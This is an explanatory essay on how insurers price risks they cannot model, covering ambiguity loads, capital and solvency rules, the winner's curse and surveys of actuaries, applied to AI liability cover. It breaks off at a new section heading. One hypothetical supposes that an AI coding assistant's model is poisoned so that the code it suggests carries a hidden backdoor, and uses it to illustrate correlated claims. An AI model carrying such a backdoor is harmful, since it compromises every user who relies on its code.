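# How insurers price risks they cannot model, and what that reveals about AI

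## How insurers set a price, and what changes when the odds are unknown

An insurer takes a fixed payment now, called the premium, and promises to pay if a stated loss happens later. For cars, houses and lives, insurers set the premium using decades of claims. Underwriters have no such record for some requests, such as cover for royal coronations, terrorist attacks and, more recently, the damage that AI systems might do. They either decline or set a price without a usable estimate of how often the loss happens, and that price often looks too high.

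*Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*, Wilkins's November 2025 article for the technology site Futurism, reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liability from their policies. Wilkins called insurers "about the closest thing we have to rational actors" and concluded, as outsiders tend to, that their unease is probably a warning. This reasoning has some force, since an underwriter who misjudges a risk loses the firm's money, while most people who make forecasts about AI lose nothing when they are wrong. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the retreat mostly to insurers not knowing which models their customers run, for what purpose, and under what controls. If that is right, a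 refusal reflects the insurer's ignorance, and the risk could be large or small.

Insurers are careful professionals with money at stake, so when they overcharge for a risk or refuse it, that could be evidence that the risk is large. Whether it is depends on what goes into a price besides the insurer's opinion of the odds.

### Who sets the price, and what is in it

An actuary estimates what a class of policies will cost. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Actuaries*, describes the work as applying mathematics, statistics and financial theory to "the economic costs of risk and uncertainty". An underwriter decides whether to accept a particular application and, for large or unusual business risks, usually also sets the price and policy wording. Reinsurers sell reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. An insurer that cannot find reinsurance for a risk has to cover all of it with its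 own money, so a reinsurer's reluctance often affects customers who have never heard of the reinsurer.

To price a policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability. A policy with a 1% chance of paying $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of paying $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000 plus $1,000, or $2,000. The pure premium is the part of the price meant to cover claims. A load is anything the insurer adds to the expected loss.

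Loads are many and often large. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Estimating Future Costs for Prospective Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention* (2017), the American professional standard for this work, lists the costs an actuary should include: losses and the expense of settling claims, operating and administrative expenses, reinsurance, and the cost of capital. Profit is either added separately or counted in the cost of capital, depending on who does the accounts. Expenses alone can exceed claims in some lines of business, according to the Board's *Expense Provisions for Prospective Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention*.

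The cost of capital accounts for much of the price when the odds are unknown. An insurer that collected only enough to cover its expected losses and expenses would fail in the first bad year. It holds capital to survive such years, and the investors who supply that capital want a return even in years when nothing happens. The capital a policy needs depends less on its expected loss than on its tail risk, the chance of a rare and very large loss. Ten thousand houses scattered across a continent may have the same expected loss as ten thousand on one flood plain, but the houses on the flood plain can all be damaged in the same week. Losses that hit many policies at once, and so do not average out, are called correlated losses, and insurers need far more capital to cover them. Because capital is finite, it also limits how much cover insurers can sell, an amount the industry calls capacity.

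Insurers may also add an ambiguity load, an extra charge for not knowing the odds. *Ambiguity and insurance*, by the economists Walker and Dietz (2012), distinguishes this from the familiar load for risk. In their model, it arises because the insurer holds enough capital to survive even the worst available estimate. They suspect that practitioners often set the charge by rule of thumb, since nobody seems to have codified it. It can also enter a price without being labelled. The 2017 standard lets an actuary aim for the average cost, the average plus a margin, or a high estimate within the reasonable range, provided the actuary discloses the choice. A figure labelled "estimated cost" may therefore already include some caution, and the underwriter may add more.

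### Known and unknown odds

The standard terms come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. The odds for a die can be calculated, while the odds of a fire can be estimated by counting burnt buildings. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* also gives the example of a champagne maker who loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and can therefore treat the breakage as a fixed cost, like labour. The owner of a single building can't average out losses this way, but an insurer can pool many buildings and charge each owner a fixed premium.

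Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked how people behave when they don't know the odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black, and another with 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. When offered $100 for drawing a red ball, most people choose the urn with the known mix, and most choose it again when the prize is for drawing black.

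No single probability can explain both of these choices. Let p be the chance of red that a person assigns to the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red implies that p is below one half, but preferring it for black implies that 1 − p is below one half, so p must be above one half. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from choices like these. People who make them act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

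Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, as when experts give a range or disagree. An ambiguity-averse insurer charges more for an ambiguous risk than for a known one with the same average probability. If underwriters behave like most of Ellsberg's subjects, they will charge more than their own estimate of the risk implies, and anyone who infers that estimate from the price will get it wrong. Ellsberg had little evidence that insurers behave this way. He put hypothetical bets to economists and decision theorists, mostly at seminars, and none of them was pricing a policy. A minority preferred the urn with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the rest.

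People usually cite Knight and Ellsberg together, but they disagree about how people act when the odds are unknown. Knight imagined two men betting on an urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls, and the other knows that there are three red for every black. Knight wrote that if the first man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal. In Knight's view, whether the odds are measurable makes no practical difference to a single isolated decision. Ellsberg's subjects thought it did make a difference, and would not swap an urn with known odds for one with unknown odds.

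Knight also recognized that insurers could cover some risks without knowing the odds. He knew that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, covered businesses against the cancellation of a coronation, and insured the weather in places with no weather records. He described such rates as "almost pure guesswork", but observed that the premiums still covered the losses as long as the guesses were "conservative and competent", because mistakes on one venture offset mistakes on another. This view is less strict than his reputation suggests. The reinsurer Gen Re, for example, sums up his distinction in a 2026 article on AI and cyber risk as "you can price risk, not uncertainty".

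That observation depends on two conditions, and both matter for AI. First, the guesses must be conservative. An insurer that relies on guesses stays solvent by guessing high, so some overcharging is normal and is little evidence about any particular risk. Second, the ventures must be unrelated, as a postponed coronation and rain at a seaside resort are. A fault in an AI model that thousands of firms depend on could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer could not count on its other guesses to make up for that one.

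### What an underwriter can do without a probability

When loss data for a new kind of cover are missing or unrepresentative, the Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to consider data from similar covers and data on the events themselves, and then to adjust for the differences. This works tolerably when the new risk closely resembles a familiar one. Otherwise, the underwriter can raise the price, lower the policy limit (the most the insurer will pay under a policy), write an exclusion (a clause that removes a stated cause of loss from cover), or refuse the business. Walker and Dietz find all of these responses in the evidence on how insurers treat ambiguous risks.

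An exclusion often removes cover that the insurer never meant to sell. A general business policy may cover damage done by a chatbot only because its wording neither mentions AI nor excludes it, which is known as silent cover. Affirmative cover expressly insures the risk, normally at a price the insurer has considered. According to CSIS, most of the blanket policies that American businesses hold were written before generative AI spread, and are generally agreed to cover it. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion to such a policy may believe the risk is large, or may only want to stop covering something it never charged for.

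Gen Re illustrates the difference between price and wording with a hypothetical insurer that holds 10,000 cyber policies. The average premium is $15,000, which brings in $150 million a year, and each policy has a limit of $2 million. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, so the insurer expects 200 claims averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total. That is $5,000 per policy, a third of the premium, and the insurer can calculate it from its records.

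Suppose 4,000 of these customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has poisoned the underlying model so that the code it suggests contains a hidden backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so the underwriter cannot compute an expected loss, but can compute the worst case. If all 4,000 policies pay out $2 million each, the loss is $8 billion, or about 53 years of premiums. If the contract caps losses from a shared software source at $100,000 per policy (a sub-limit), the worst case falls to $400 million, about 267% of one year's premium. Adding the ordinary $50 million brings the total to 300%, and many cyber reinsurance treaties stop paying at around 300% of the premium that the reinsurer receives.

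That calculation uses only counts, limits and premiums. An outsider who saw only the $100,000 sub-limit could not tell whether the underwriter put the chance of the backdoor at one in ten or one in a million, and the underwriter did not need to estimate it at all. The cap also depends on the insurer knowing which policyholders rely on which suppliers. If every policyholder turned out to share a supplier the insurer had missed, the same sub-limit would allow a loss of $1 billion.

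### Reading a price backward

A price, unlike a refusal, at least supplies a number to work from. Take a policy that pays $1 million if a certain event happens within the year and nothing otherwise, and suppose that it costs $25,000. The implied probability is the probability of loss that would make the premium fair, under stated assumptions about loads:

implied probability = (premium − loads) ÷ payout

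With no loads, the implied probability is $25,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 2.5%. But if expenses take 30% of the premium, or $7,500, and the capital behind the policy costs $5,000, only $12,500 is left for claims. The implied probability is then 1.25%, half the first figure.

Suppose the underwriter also added $7,500 because the experts disagreed. Only $5,000 remains, and the implied probability is 0.5%. The customer still sees a price of $25,000, so someone who knows the price but not the loads could defend estimates from 0.5% to 2.5%. The ambiguity load is also hardest to guess when the odds are most obscure. The true probability could even be above 2.5%, because an insurer trying to win a new market may charge less than the cover costs. Estimates from real premiums have all these problems and must also account for partial payouts, which the example leaves out.

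### Four explanations for a high price

When an insurer charges a lot for a new risk or refuses to cover it, it may have evidence that the expected loss is high, since underwriters see claims and application forms that the public does not. If that is the reason, prices should change when evidence about the danger changes, and the risks that insurers refused should on the whole have turned out worse than the ones they accepted.

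Ambiguity-averse insurers would instead charge more when a probability is vague than when it is precise, even if the average is the same. Researchers can test this by giving underwriters two versions of a case that differ only in how well the odds are known.

Insurers may also herd, setting prices or terms by what other insurers do instead of by their own evidence. If twenty insurers all decline a risk after studying it separately, an outsider can count twenty judgments, though perhaps from overlapping data, but only one if nineteen of them copied the first. Signs of herding would include near-identical wording and changes of terms that follow a market leader's without any new information about losses.

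Scarce capacity, the least psychological of the four, means that insurers may lack the capital to carry a loss of the relevant size, whatever they think of its probability. The insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong*, said that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for AI providers or for a systemic, correlated risk. If capacity drives prices, they should jump after a disaster drains insurers' capital, even for risks the disaster did not make more likely, and ease as new capital arrives.

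These explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice. The insurer in Walker and Dietz's model charges more when estimates conflict, as an ambiguity-averse person would, but it does so because a solvency rule makes it hold more capital. An underwriter might copy a competitor's exclusion on the reasonable guess that the competitor knows more, in which case the copying passes on some information. If an insurer cannot tell careful users of AI from reckless ones, which is the ignorance CSIS describes, it has to charge both the same price. The careful users find that price poor value and leave, and the insurer is left with the reckless ones. It might then refuse the whole class of business even if the average user of AI were quite safe.

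## Theory: why a premium can exceed the expected loss

An insurer may charge more when the probability of a loss is uncertain, even if it isn't averse to that uncertainty. When many policies share the same uncertain probability, their losses are correlated, so the insurer needs more capital to cover them. A calculation with 1,000 homes shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes. Each has some chance of a $100,000 loss in the coming year, and a loss at one home doesn't affect the chance of a loss at another. If the insurer knows that the chance is 1.25%, it expects 12.5 claims totaling $1.25 million, or $1,250 per home. The standard deviation of the total, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is $100,000 times the square root of 1,000 × 0.0125 × 0.9875, or about $351,000.

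Now suppose the chance is either 0.5% or 2%, the same for every home, and the insurer thinks these equally likely. The expected total is still $1.25 million, but there would be about 5 claims on average if the chance is 0.5% and about 20 if it is 2%, and luck can move the actual number above or below either figure. Luck adds 12.3 to the variance (the standard deviation squared), and not knowing the chance adds 7.5 squared, or 56.3. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum, about 8.3 claims or $828,000.

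Selling more policies only helps with the luck. For n homes, each with a possible loss L and an uncertain probability p, the variance of the average claim per home is:

L² × [average of p(1 − p) ÷ n + variance of p]

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. If the insurer knows the probability, going from 1,000 homes to 100,000 cuts the standard deviation per home from $351 to $35. If it doesn't, the standard deviation falls only from $828 to $751, and no number of homes can bring it below $750. The shared uncertainty gives any two homes a correlation of only about 0.5%, but with 1,000 homes that more than doubles the standard deviation of the total loss. To dilute this uncertainty, the insurer would have to take on other kinds of business that depend on unrelated guesses, such as the coronations and seaside weather that Knight described.

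Uncertainty about the probability raises the price because the insurer needs more capital. Suppose it must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and that the capital it holds for this costs 10% a year. It needs enough for 22 claims, or $2.2 million, if the probability is known, and enough for 31 claims if it is uncertain. The annual cost of capital therefore rises from $220 to $310 per home, and the premium before expenses from $1,470 to $1,560. If capital cost nothing, an insurer interested only in average profit would charge $1,250 in both cases.

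Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, derive a related prediction from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice. In this theory, a cautious insurer weights outcomes by their probabilities but counts large losses more than proportionally. It should charge more for ambiguous odds when losses are independent, but not when they are perfectly correlated, so that one flaw ruins every home or none. In the correlated case, the insurer faces a 1.25% chance of a single $100 million loss, whether that probability is a firm estimate or the average of two guesses. An insurer that still charges more for ambiguity in this case must have some other reason.

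### Insurers that dislike vague odds

One possible reason is plain pessimism. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule, usually called maxmin, for people who take several probabilities seriously and cannot choose among them. They evaluate each option at the probability that is worst for it, and take the option that does best on this test:

value of an option = lowest expected utility across all the probabilities considered

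An insurer that follows this rule, and is otherwise indifferent to risk, prices the homes at 2% and charges $2,000 each. A milder version, α-maxmin, mixes the extremes:

premium = [α × highest p + (1 − α) × lowest p] × L

With α at 1 the premium is again $2,000, with α at 0.75 it is $1,625, and with α at 0.5 it returns to $1,250. The estimates in the middle have no effect. Ten more experts who all said 1.25% would not change the premium, but one who said 5% would raise it. So the price depends heavily on whose estimates the insurer admits. Bradley, in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, holds that the insurer has to settle how large the set of estimates should be before it can decide reasonably, and tries to base the answer on how much confidence the decision calls for.

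Doherty and Kleindorfer (2003), in *Ambiguity and the Insurance of Catastrophic Losses*, use a different worst case, the loss itself. Their insurer puts weight c on the loss happening for certain and the rest on its ordinary estimate, which implies:

premium = (1 − c) × pL + c × L

For a rare loss, even a small c raises the premium substantially. At p = 1.25% and c = 1%, the premium for one home is about $2,238, nearly 80% above the expected loss. Someone who worked backward from that premium without knowing about c would conclude that the insurer put the chance of a loss above 2.2%.

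Under the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, every estimate counts. The insurer works out its expected utility under each estimate, passes the results through a function φ that penalises bad ones, and averages them by how likely it thinks each estimate is. In the notation of Walker and Dietz, with the integral over estimates written as a sum:

value = Σ (weight on estimate i) × φ(expected utility under estimate i)

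If φ is a straight line, the insurer is neutral towards ambiguity. If φ is concave (bends downward), the insurer is averse to it. For the homes, a premium of $1,250 gives an expected profit of $750,000 under the low estimate and an expected loss of the same size under the high one. An ambiguity-averse insurer won't accept that premium.

The ambiguity load per home depends on how many homes the insurer covers. If φ(x) = −e^(−x), with x in millions of dollars, the load is about 28 cents for a single home, $258 per home for 1,000 homes and $428 per home for 2,000. As the book grows, the premium approaches the maxmin figure of $2,000. This reverses the usual pattern in insurance, where each policy gets cheaper to carry as the pool expands.

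The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth located the distortion in the judgment itself. In their anchoring model of 1985, a person starts from a best estimate p, imagines other values it might take, and adjusts:

judged probability = p + k(1 − p − p^b)

Here k measures how ambiguous the estimate is, and b measures how readily the person imagines higher values compared with lower ones. The term 1 − p is the range of probabilities above the estimate, which is nearly the whole range for a rare event. With k = 0.01 and b = 1, an estimate of 0.1% becomes 1.1%, eleven times as high, while 1.25% becomes 2.2% and 10% becomes 10.8%. An estimate of 50% does not change, and 90% drops slightly. A larger b makes the person more cautious and moves the point at which the estimate does not change above 50%. The proportional markup should therefore be largest for rare losses and turn into a discount for very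 likely ones.

In the anchoring model, unlike the others, a premium reveals the insurer's estimate of the risk, though ambiguity has inflated that estimate. A maxmin insurer may think 1.25% is the best single figure and still charge for 2%, whereas an anchoring insurer has come to believe the higher figure.

None of these formulas justifies dropping the ambiguity load when losses are perfectly correlated. An otherwise risk-neutral insurer would add the same amount to the premiums for the 1,000 homes whether their losses were independent or all-or-nothing. The formulas differ from expected utility on this point.

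### Capital and the chance of ruin

Insurance companies often work to a cruder goal, which is to keep the chance of insolvency below some limit. Economists call this a safety-first rule, and the version that insurance researchers use goes back to work by James Stone in 1973. Hogarth and Kunreuther write it, in effect, as choosing the lowest premium for which:

probability (claims − premiums > reserves) < γ

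where γ is the chance of ruin that the insurer will tolerate. The European Union's Solvency II rules set a similar limit, 0.5% over one year.

This rule explains refusals better than the formulas above. Suppose either all 1,000 homes suffer the loss or none do, and the insurer has $20 million in reserves. If the chance of the loss is above the limit, the insurer must be able to pay the full $100 million, so it needs $80 million in premiums even though the expected loss is only $1.25 million. No customer would pay that, so the insurer declines. It would also decline if the chance were 1% or 10%.

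Stone's rule assumes one agreed probability distribution. In the later version of their paper, which the reinsurer Munich Re helped to fund, Walker and Dietz extend it to insurers with several. Their insurer holds the smallest amount of capital, Z, for which:

α × (highest estimate of the chance that losses exceed Z) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate) ≤ θ

where θ is the permitted chance of ruin. It then prices a new contract at:

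premium = expected loss + y × (Z with the contract − Z without it)

where y is the annual cost of capital. The expected loss is an ordinary average over the estimates. The insurer's attitude to ambiguity, α, affects the price only through the capital. In *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use the same basic structure to price cover for errors by AI classifiers, such as cancers missed on mammograms: a loaded expected payout, plus a charge at the insurer's cost of capital for the tail risk beyond it.

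For the 1,000 independent homes, an insurer with α = 1 needs enough capital for 32 claims, one more than it would need with no aversion to ambiguity. Holding capital for that extra claim adds only $10 to the premium per home. Ambiguity raises this insurer's price by $100 in all, but $90 of that would remain even if the insurer had no aversion to ambiguity. An observer who attributed the whole $100 to a dislike of uncertainty would greatly overstate its effect.

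Walker and Dietz also derive explicit ambiguity loads. Where the estimates of a contract's average result are spread evenly over a range, and the experts who are gloomy about this contract are equally gloomy about the rest of the book, their formula simplifies to:

ambiguity load = (2α − 1) × y ÷ (1 + y) × half the width of the range

So the load grows with disagreement and with the cost of capital, and is zero when α = 0.5. It could also shrink or turn negative if the forecast that is worst for the new contract is good for the existing book, because the new contract would then hedge that book.

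Whether α = 0.5 means neutrality toward ambiguity depends on what is averaged. The general rule averages the chances of ruin, while the pricing formulas average the amounts of capital needed under the extreme estimates. For the homes, those amounts are $1.2 million and $3.2 million. Their average is $2.2 million, exactly what the insurer needs when it knows the probability, so ambiguity seems to add no cost. Averaging the chances of ruin with the same equal weights gives a capital requirement of $3.1 million. An insurer that holds this much can therefore look averse to ambiguity under the pricing formulas, even though it weights the two estimates equally.

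*Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) applied the approach to hurricane damage, averaging amounts of capital. It priced cover for about 5 million homes in Florida using 15 hurricane models that disagreed about how often storms would come. It assumed that the insurer had no other business, had to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, and paid 10% for capital. With α = 0.5, the midpoint, the premium was $11.3 billion, about three times the expected loss of $3.8 billion. The other $7.5 billion was for capital. With α = 1, for the most averse insurer, the premium rose only to $13.6 billion, about three and a half times the expected loss. Most of the excess over the expected loss was therefore the cost of having enough capital to pay claims after a very bad year.

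The premium also depended on which models were included. Without the most pessimistic one, the premium at α = 0.5 fell to about $10.1 billion. The models disagreed about how well 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica would withstand wind, and raising α from 0.5 to 1 increased the premium for those homes by 43%. Dietz and Niehörster knew of no direct evidence of real insurers' α, so these figures show what the pricing model implies, and insurers may behave differently.

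Many insurers merge competing models into one distribution before they set a price. For Florida, averaging the models' probabilities with equal weights produced premiums that would have had to be multiplied by at least 1.15 to reach the α = 0.5 figure. The rules of thumb that actuaries use under ambiguity may partly make up for the caution lost in averaging.

When losses are perfectly correlated, ambiguity about their probability can greatly raise the premium if the estimates are near the capital rule's limit, but it hardly matters elsewhere. Suppose all 1,000 homes are lost together or not at all, and experts put the chance at 0.1% or 0.7%. The average, 0.4%, is under the 0.5% limit, so an insurer that averages the two estimates needs no capital for this loss, and the premium before expenses is $400 per home. An insurer that uses the worst estimate must hold all $100 million, which at 10%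 costs $10 million a year and raises the premium to $10,400 per home. If the estimates are instead 1% and 3%, both insurers must hold the full amount, so ambiguity makes no difference.

The safety-first approach has done fairly well against its main rival, expected utility. According to Dietz and Niehörster, Berger and Kunreuther showed in 1994 that expected utility can produce an ambiguity load only if ambiguity increases the correlation between the insurer's policies, as it does for the 1,000 independent homes. Berger and Kunreuther found that a safety-first insurer fitted the survey results better, though they had to assume a rather special kind of ambiguity to show this.

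Doherty and Kleindorfer point out that much of the difficulty comes from charging in advance. An insurer that doesn't know the expected loss can't tell what premium to collect beforehand, but it can still move money afterwards from customers who had no losses to customers who did. In their model, the best contract combines an ordinary premium with an extra charge after a catastrophe, as in a mutual insurer whose members share the losses. The kinds of contract insurers offer are therefore evidence about whether ambiguity is the obstacle. If it is, insurers should be more willing to sell cover whose price they can adjust later. An extra charge wouldn't help much if the catastrophe struck every member at once, because nobody would be left to pay it.

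### Competitors, customers and blame

An insurer may also raise its price because winning the business can be a sign that its quote was too low. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, illustrates this with an auction in which the bidder who most overvalues a painting wins it. In insurance the lowest quote wins, so the danger is underestimating the loss.

Suppose the true cost is $1,250 per home and three insurers estimate it independently, each equally likely to arrive at $500, $1,250 or $2,000. Their estimates are right on average. But if each quotes its own estimate and the customer takes the cheapest, the winning quote averages $750 and the winner loses an average of $500 per home, a result known as the winner's curse. With five insurers, the winning quote averages about $602. Three insurers that understood the curse would each add $500 to their estimates,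 and the winner would break even on average.

According to Hogarth and Kunreuther, Mumpower (1991) applied the winner's curse to ambiguous risks in *Risk, Ambiguity, Insurance, and the Winner's Curse*, arguing that the vaguer the probability, the more an insurer should add to its premium to protect itself. This holds even for an insurer that doesn't dislike ambiguity, because customers will mostly choose it when it has set its price too low. More competition may even raise prices. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party cites work by the economists Bulow and Klemperer in which extra bidders make everyone more cautious, because each worries more about what the others know.

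Insurers may not always add enough to the expected loss. The same report summarises a 1994 paper by Harrington and Danzon on the very low prices in American liability insurance in the early 1980s. They found that insurers with little to lose from failing, which could gamble on cheap policies, explained the low prices better than insurers misled by poor information. They measured poor information only roughly, by how new an insurer was to the business, but the result suggests that an insurer may charge a low price for an uncertain risk because it has little to lose.

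Adverse selection occurs when safe customers leave because an insurer charges them the same as risky ones. Careful users of AI might leave for this reason. Suppose that half of the 1,000 homes have a 0.5% chance of loss and half have a 2% chance, and that the owners know which they are but the insurer doesn't. If everyone buys, the insurer faces about the same $351,000 standard deviation as if every home had a known 1.25% chance of loss, because the proportions of safe and risky homes are fixed. But at a premium of $1,250, the owners of safe homes would pay two and a half times their expected loss of $500. If they leave, the remaining homes have an expected loss of $2,000 each.

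An insurer that foresees this may charge $2,000 from the start. That premium would be a fair estimate of the risk among people who still want to buy, but not of the risk in general. Inspections, detailed application forms and anything that gives better-informed people a reason to be honest should lower the price. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party describes an argument of this kind by Cummins and Doherty. Brokers often know more than the insurer about a business customer. If the insurer pays them partly by how profitable the policies turn out to be, they gain by bringing it good risks, so it can quote lower prices.

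Finally, the people who set prices have careers to protect. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite a model by the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz in which managers receive a share of profits but suffer a large penalty if the firm becomes insolvent. The firm then acts as if it were averse to risk, even if its shareholders, who can spread their money over many firms, would prefer it to take more risk. Actuaries face a related pressure because they have to justify their recommendations to underwriters, and a price with a margin for ambiguity is easier to defend than one without. The psychologists Curley, Yates and Abrams found that people avoid ambiguous choices partly because they expect to have to justify themselves to others.

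Fear of blame should make underwriters more likely to refuse a strange risk than to charge a high price for it. If an underwriter accepts such a risk at four times the expected loss and it goes wrong, the claim is recorded under the underwriter's name, but nobody records the profitable policies that the underwriter turned down. The fear should also be stronger for correlated losses, since one conspicuous disaster is harder to explain than many small claims with the same total.

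### Telling the theories apart

More than one of these theories may explain part of a single premium, so a high price alone doesn't show which ones apply. A survey can remove the conditions that some of them depend on. If it gives underwriters a hypothetical risk with a stated average probability, no competitors and no self-selection by customers, then neither the winner's curse nor adverse selection gives them a reason to charge more for ambiguity, although underwriters may still do so out of habit. If the losses are also perfectly correlated, expected utility gives them no reason either.

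| Theory | What ambiguity does to price | When the insurer refuses | Independent against perfectly correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Raises it if many policies share the unknown probability | When customers won't pay for the added risk | Load for independent losses, none for perfectly correlated ones |
| Maxmin and α-maxmin | Moves it towards the most pessimistic estimate | When customers won't pay a near-worst-case price | Same load for both |
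| Smooth ambiguity | Raises it with the spread of estimates and the size of the book | When the book is already large and customers won't pay the growing load | Same load for both |
| Anchoring | Raises it most, in proportion, for rare losses; lowers it for very likely ones | Mostly for rare losses, when customers find the price absurd | Same load for both |
| Safety-first with capital rules | Raises it by the cost of any extra capital | When the possible loss is too big for its reserves, almost whatever the probability | Load for independent losses; for perfectly correlated ones, a jump near the solvency limit and otherwise none |
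| Adverse selection | Raises it if customers know more than the insurer | When too few safe customers would stay | No difference |
| Winner's curse | Raises it with disagreement among competing insurers | When competitors clearly know more | No difference |
| Fear of blame | Raises it if the price will be hard to justify | Readily, since refusals leave no claims | Larger load, and more refusals, for correlated losses |

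## Surveys of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, 1989 to 1995

In surveys published between 1989 and 1995, the psychologist Robin Hogarth, the economist Howard Kunreuther and several colleagues asked people who priced insurance for a living to price hypothetical risks of this kind. Economists still rely on the results. *Correlation Ambiguity, Diversification Fragility, and Insurance Pricing* (2026), for example, cites them as evidence of how insurers respond to imprecise or conflicting information. The researchers chose and stated the probability of loss, which nobody knows for a real new risk, so a reader can see how far each price departs from it.

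Hogarth and Kunreuther began with experiments in which actuaries and other economically trained people priced insurance, sometimes as buyers and sometimes as sellers. Their later summary of results from 1985 and 1989 reported that, when a loss was unlikely, buyers offered more and sellers asked more for insurance if the odds were ambiguous than if they were known. The effect weakened as the loss became likelier, and buyers came to prefer ambiguous odds. *The Role of Actuaries and Underwriters in Insuring Ambiguous Risks* (Kunreuther, 1989) attributed insurers' refusal to cover pollution liability to ambiguity. Experiments with actuaries could make that plausible but hardly settle it, since insurers that dropped such cover in the mid-1980s also complained that court decisions had made the possible losses incalculable.

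### Actuaries pricing a warranty

For their 1992 paper, Hogarth and Kunreuther wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the North American body for actuaries who work on property and liability insurance. Of these, 463 (40%) sent back usable prices. On average they had nearly 14 years' experience.

Each actuary imagined advising a computer manufacturer on a one-year warranty for a component that cost $100 to repair. The researchers varied four things: whether the firm would sell 10,000 computers or 100,000, whether the chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, whether failures were independent or came from a shared flaw that would break every computer or none, and whether the experts agreed. They assigned the resulting 24 versions at random. In the ambiguous versions, test results had confused the experts and they disagreed. The actuary still received a single figure as "your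 best estimate", with a warning not to be at all confident in it.

The researchers reported many of the answers as coverage per dollar of premium:

coverage per dollar = payout ÷ premium

If a $100 repair has a 1% chance of being needed, the fair pure premium is $1, or $100 of cover per dollar. For 100,000 computers with a shared flaw and a 1% risk of failure, the median actuary offered $82 of cover per dollar when the experts agreed and $9 when they did not, which works out to about $1.22 and $11.11 per computer. The higher price would be fair only if the chance of failure were 11.1%. The table converts all the medians for 100,000 computers into prices.

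| Chance of failure | Expected loss | Independent, experts agree | Independent, experts disagree | Shared flaw, experts agree | Shared flaw, experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

The shared flaw is the cleanest test of ambiguity aversion because it makes the whole warranty a single bet on a $10 million loss. Under expected utility theory, even a very risk-averse actuary has no reason to charge more for that bet when the 1% probability is vague. The winner's curse and adverse selection were also unlikely explanations for higher prices, because the scenario had no rival insurers and people buying a brand-new model would hardly know more about the component than its maker.

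The ninefold jump is nevertheless unreliable, because each median in the table comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries. Hogarth and Kunreuther's own paper uses the average ratio of expected loss to price, and on that measure the price for the same risk tripled, from about $1.67 to $5. With 10,000 computers instead of 100,000, it rose only from $1.96 to $2.50. The actuaries may have been more nervous about a possible loss of $10 million than one of $1 million, but the number of computers had no statistically significant effect in the survey as a whole, so the difference could be chance.

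Pooling the versions gives a more reliable estimate. Across all the shared-flaw versions, the average ratio of expected loss to price was 0.60 when the experts agreed and 0.36 when they disagreed, a price increase of about two thirds. With independent failures, the increase was about half. Both effects were far too large to be due to chance. Hogarth and Kunreuther excluded four of the 463 quotes as outliers because they were below the expected loss. This raises the average prices slightly, but it cannot account for differences of this size.

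Ambiguity also seems to have mattered more for rarer losses. Averaged across the other conditions, it roughly doubled the price of a 0.1% risk, but raised the price of a 1% risk by about 60% and a 10% risk by about a third. Einhorn and Hogarth's anchoring model predicts this pattern. If the pattern holds generally, premiums overstate the insurer's best estimate most when the loss is very unlikely.

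Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the form, and 70 of these notes were clear enough to classify. Twenty actuaries calculated the expected loss and quoted it as the price. Thirty calculated it and then quoted a higher price without explaining the difference. Fifteen multiplied it by an explicit factor for risk, and five added a share of the standard deviation. In another scenario, with a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss, one actuary asked for the expected loss of $35,000 when the probability was known. When it was ambiguous, the same actuary multiplied by a "conf factor" of 1.25 and asked for $43,750. Another wanted a "20% hedge". A third divided the expected loss by 0.7 for a 1% risk and by 0.8 for a 65% risk, again adding more for the rarer loss. These multipliers look like the rules of thumb that Walker and Dietz suspected, and they are much smaller than the ninefold jump.

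Five more actuaries agreed to explain their prices in detail. One, given an ambiguous 10% chance of a shared flaw, wanted either to refuse cover or to charge nearly the full payout. This actuary cited little confidence in the estimate, but also worried about ruin and about a drop in earnings that would draw the attention of directors, shareholders, regulators and the trade press. So while the shared-flaw versions rule out expected utility as the whole explanation, they can't distinguish a dislike of vague odds from fear of insolvency or blame. Several respondents to the main survey complained that they didn't know how much the company could afford to lose.

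### Underwriters and the leaking tank

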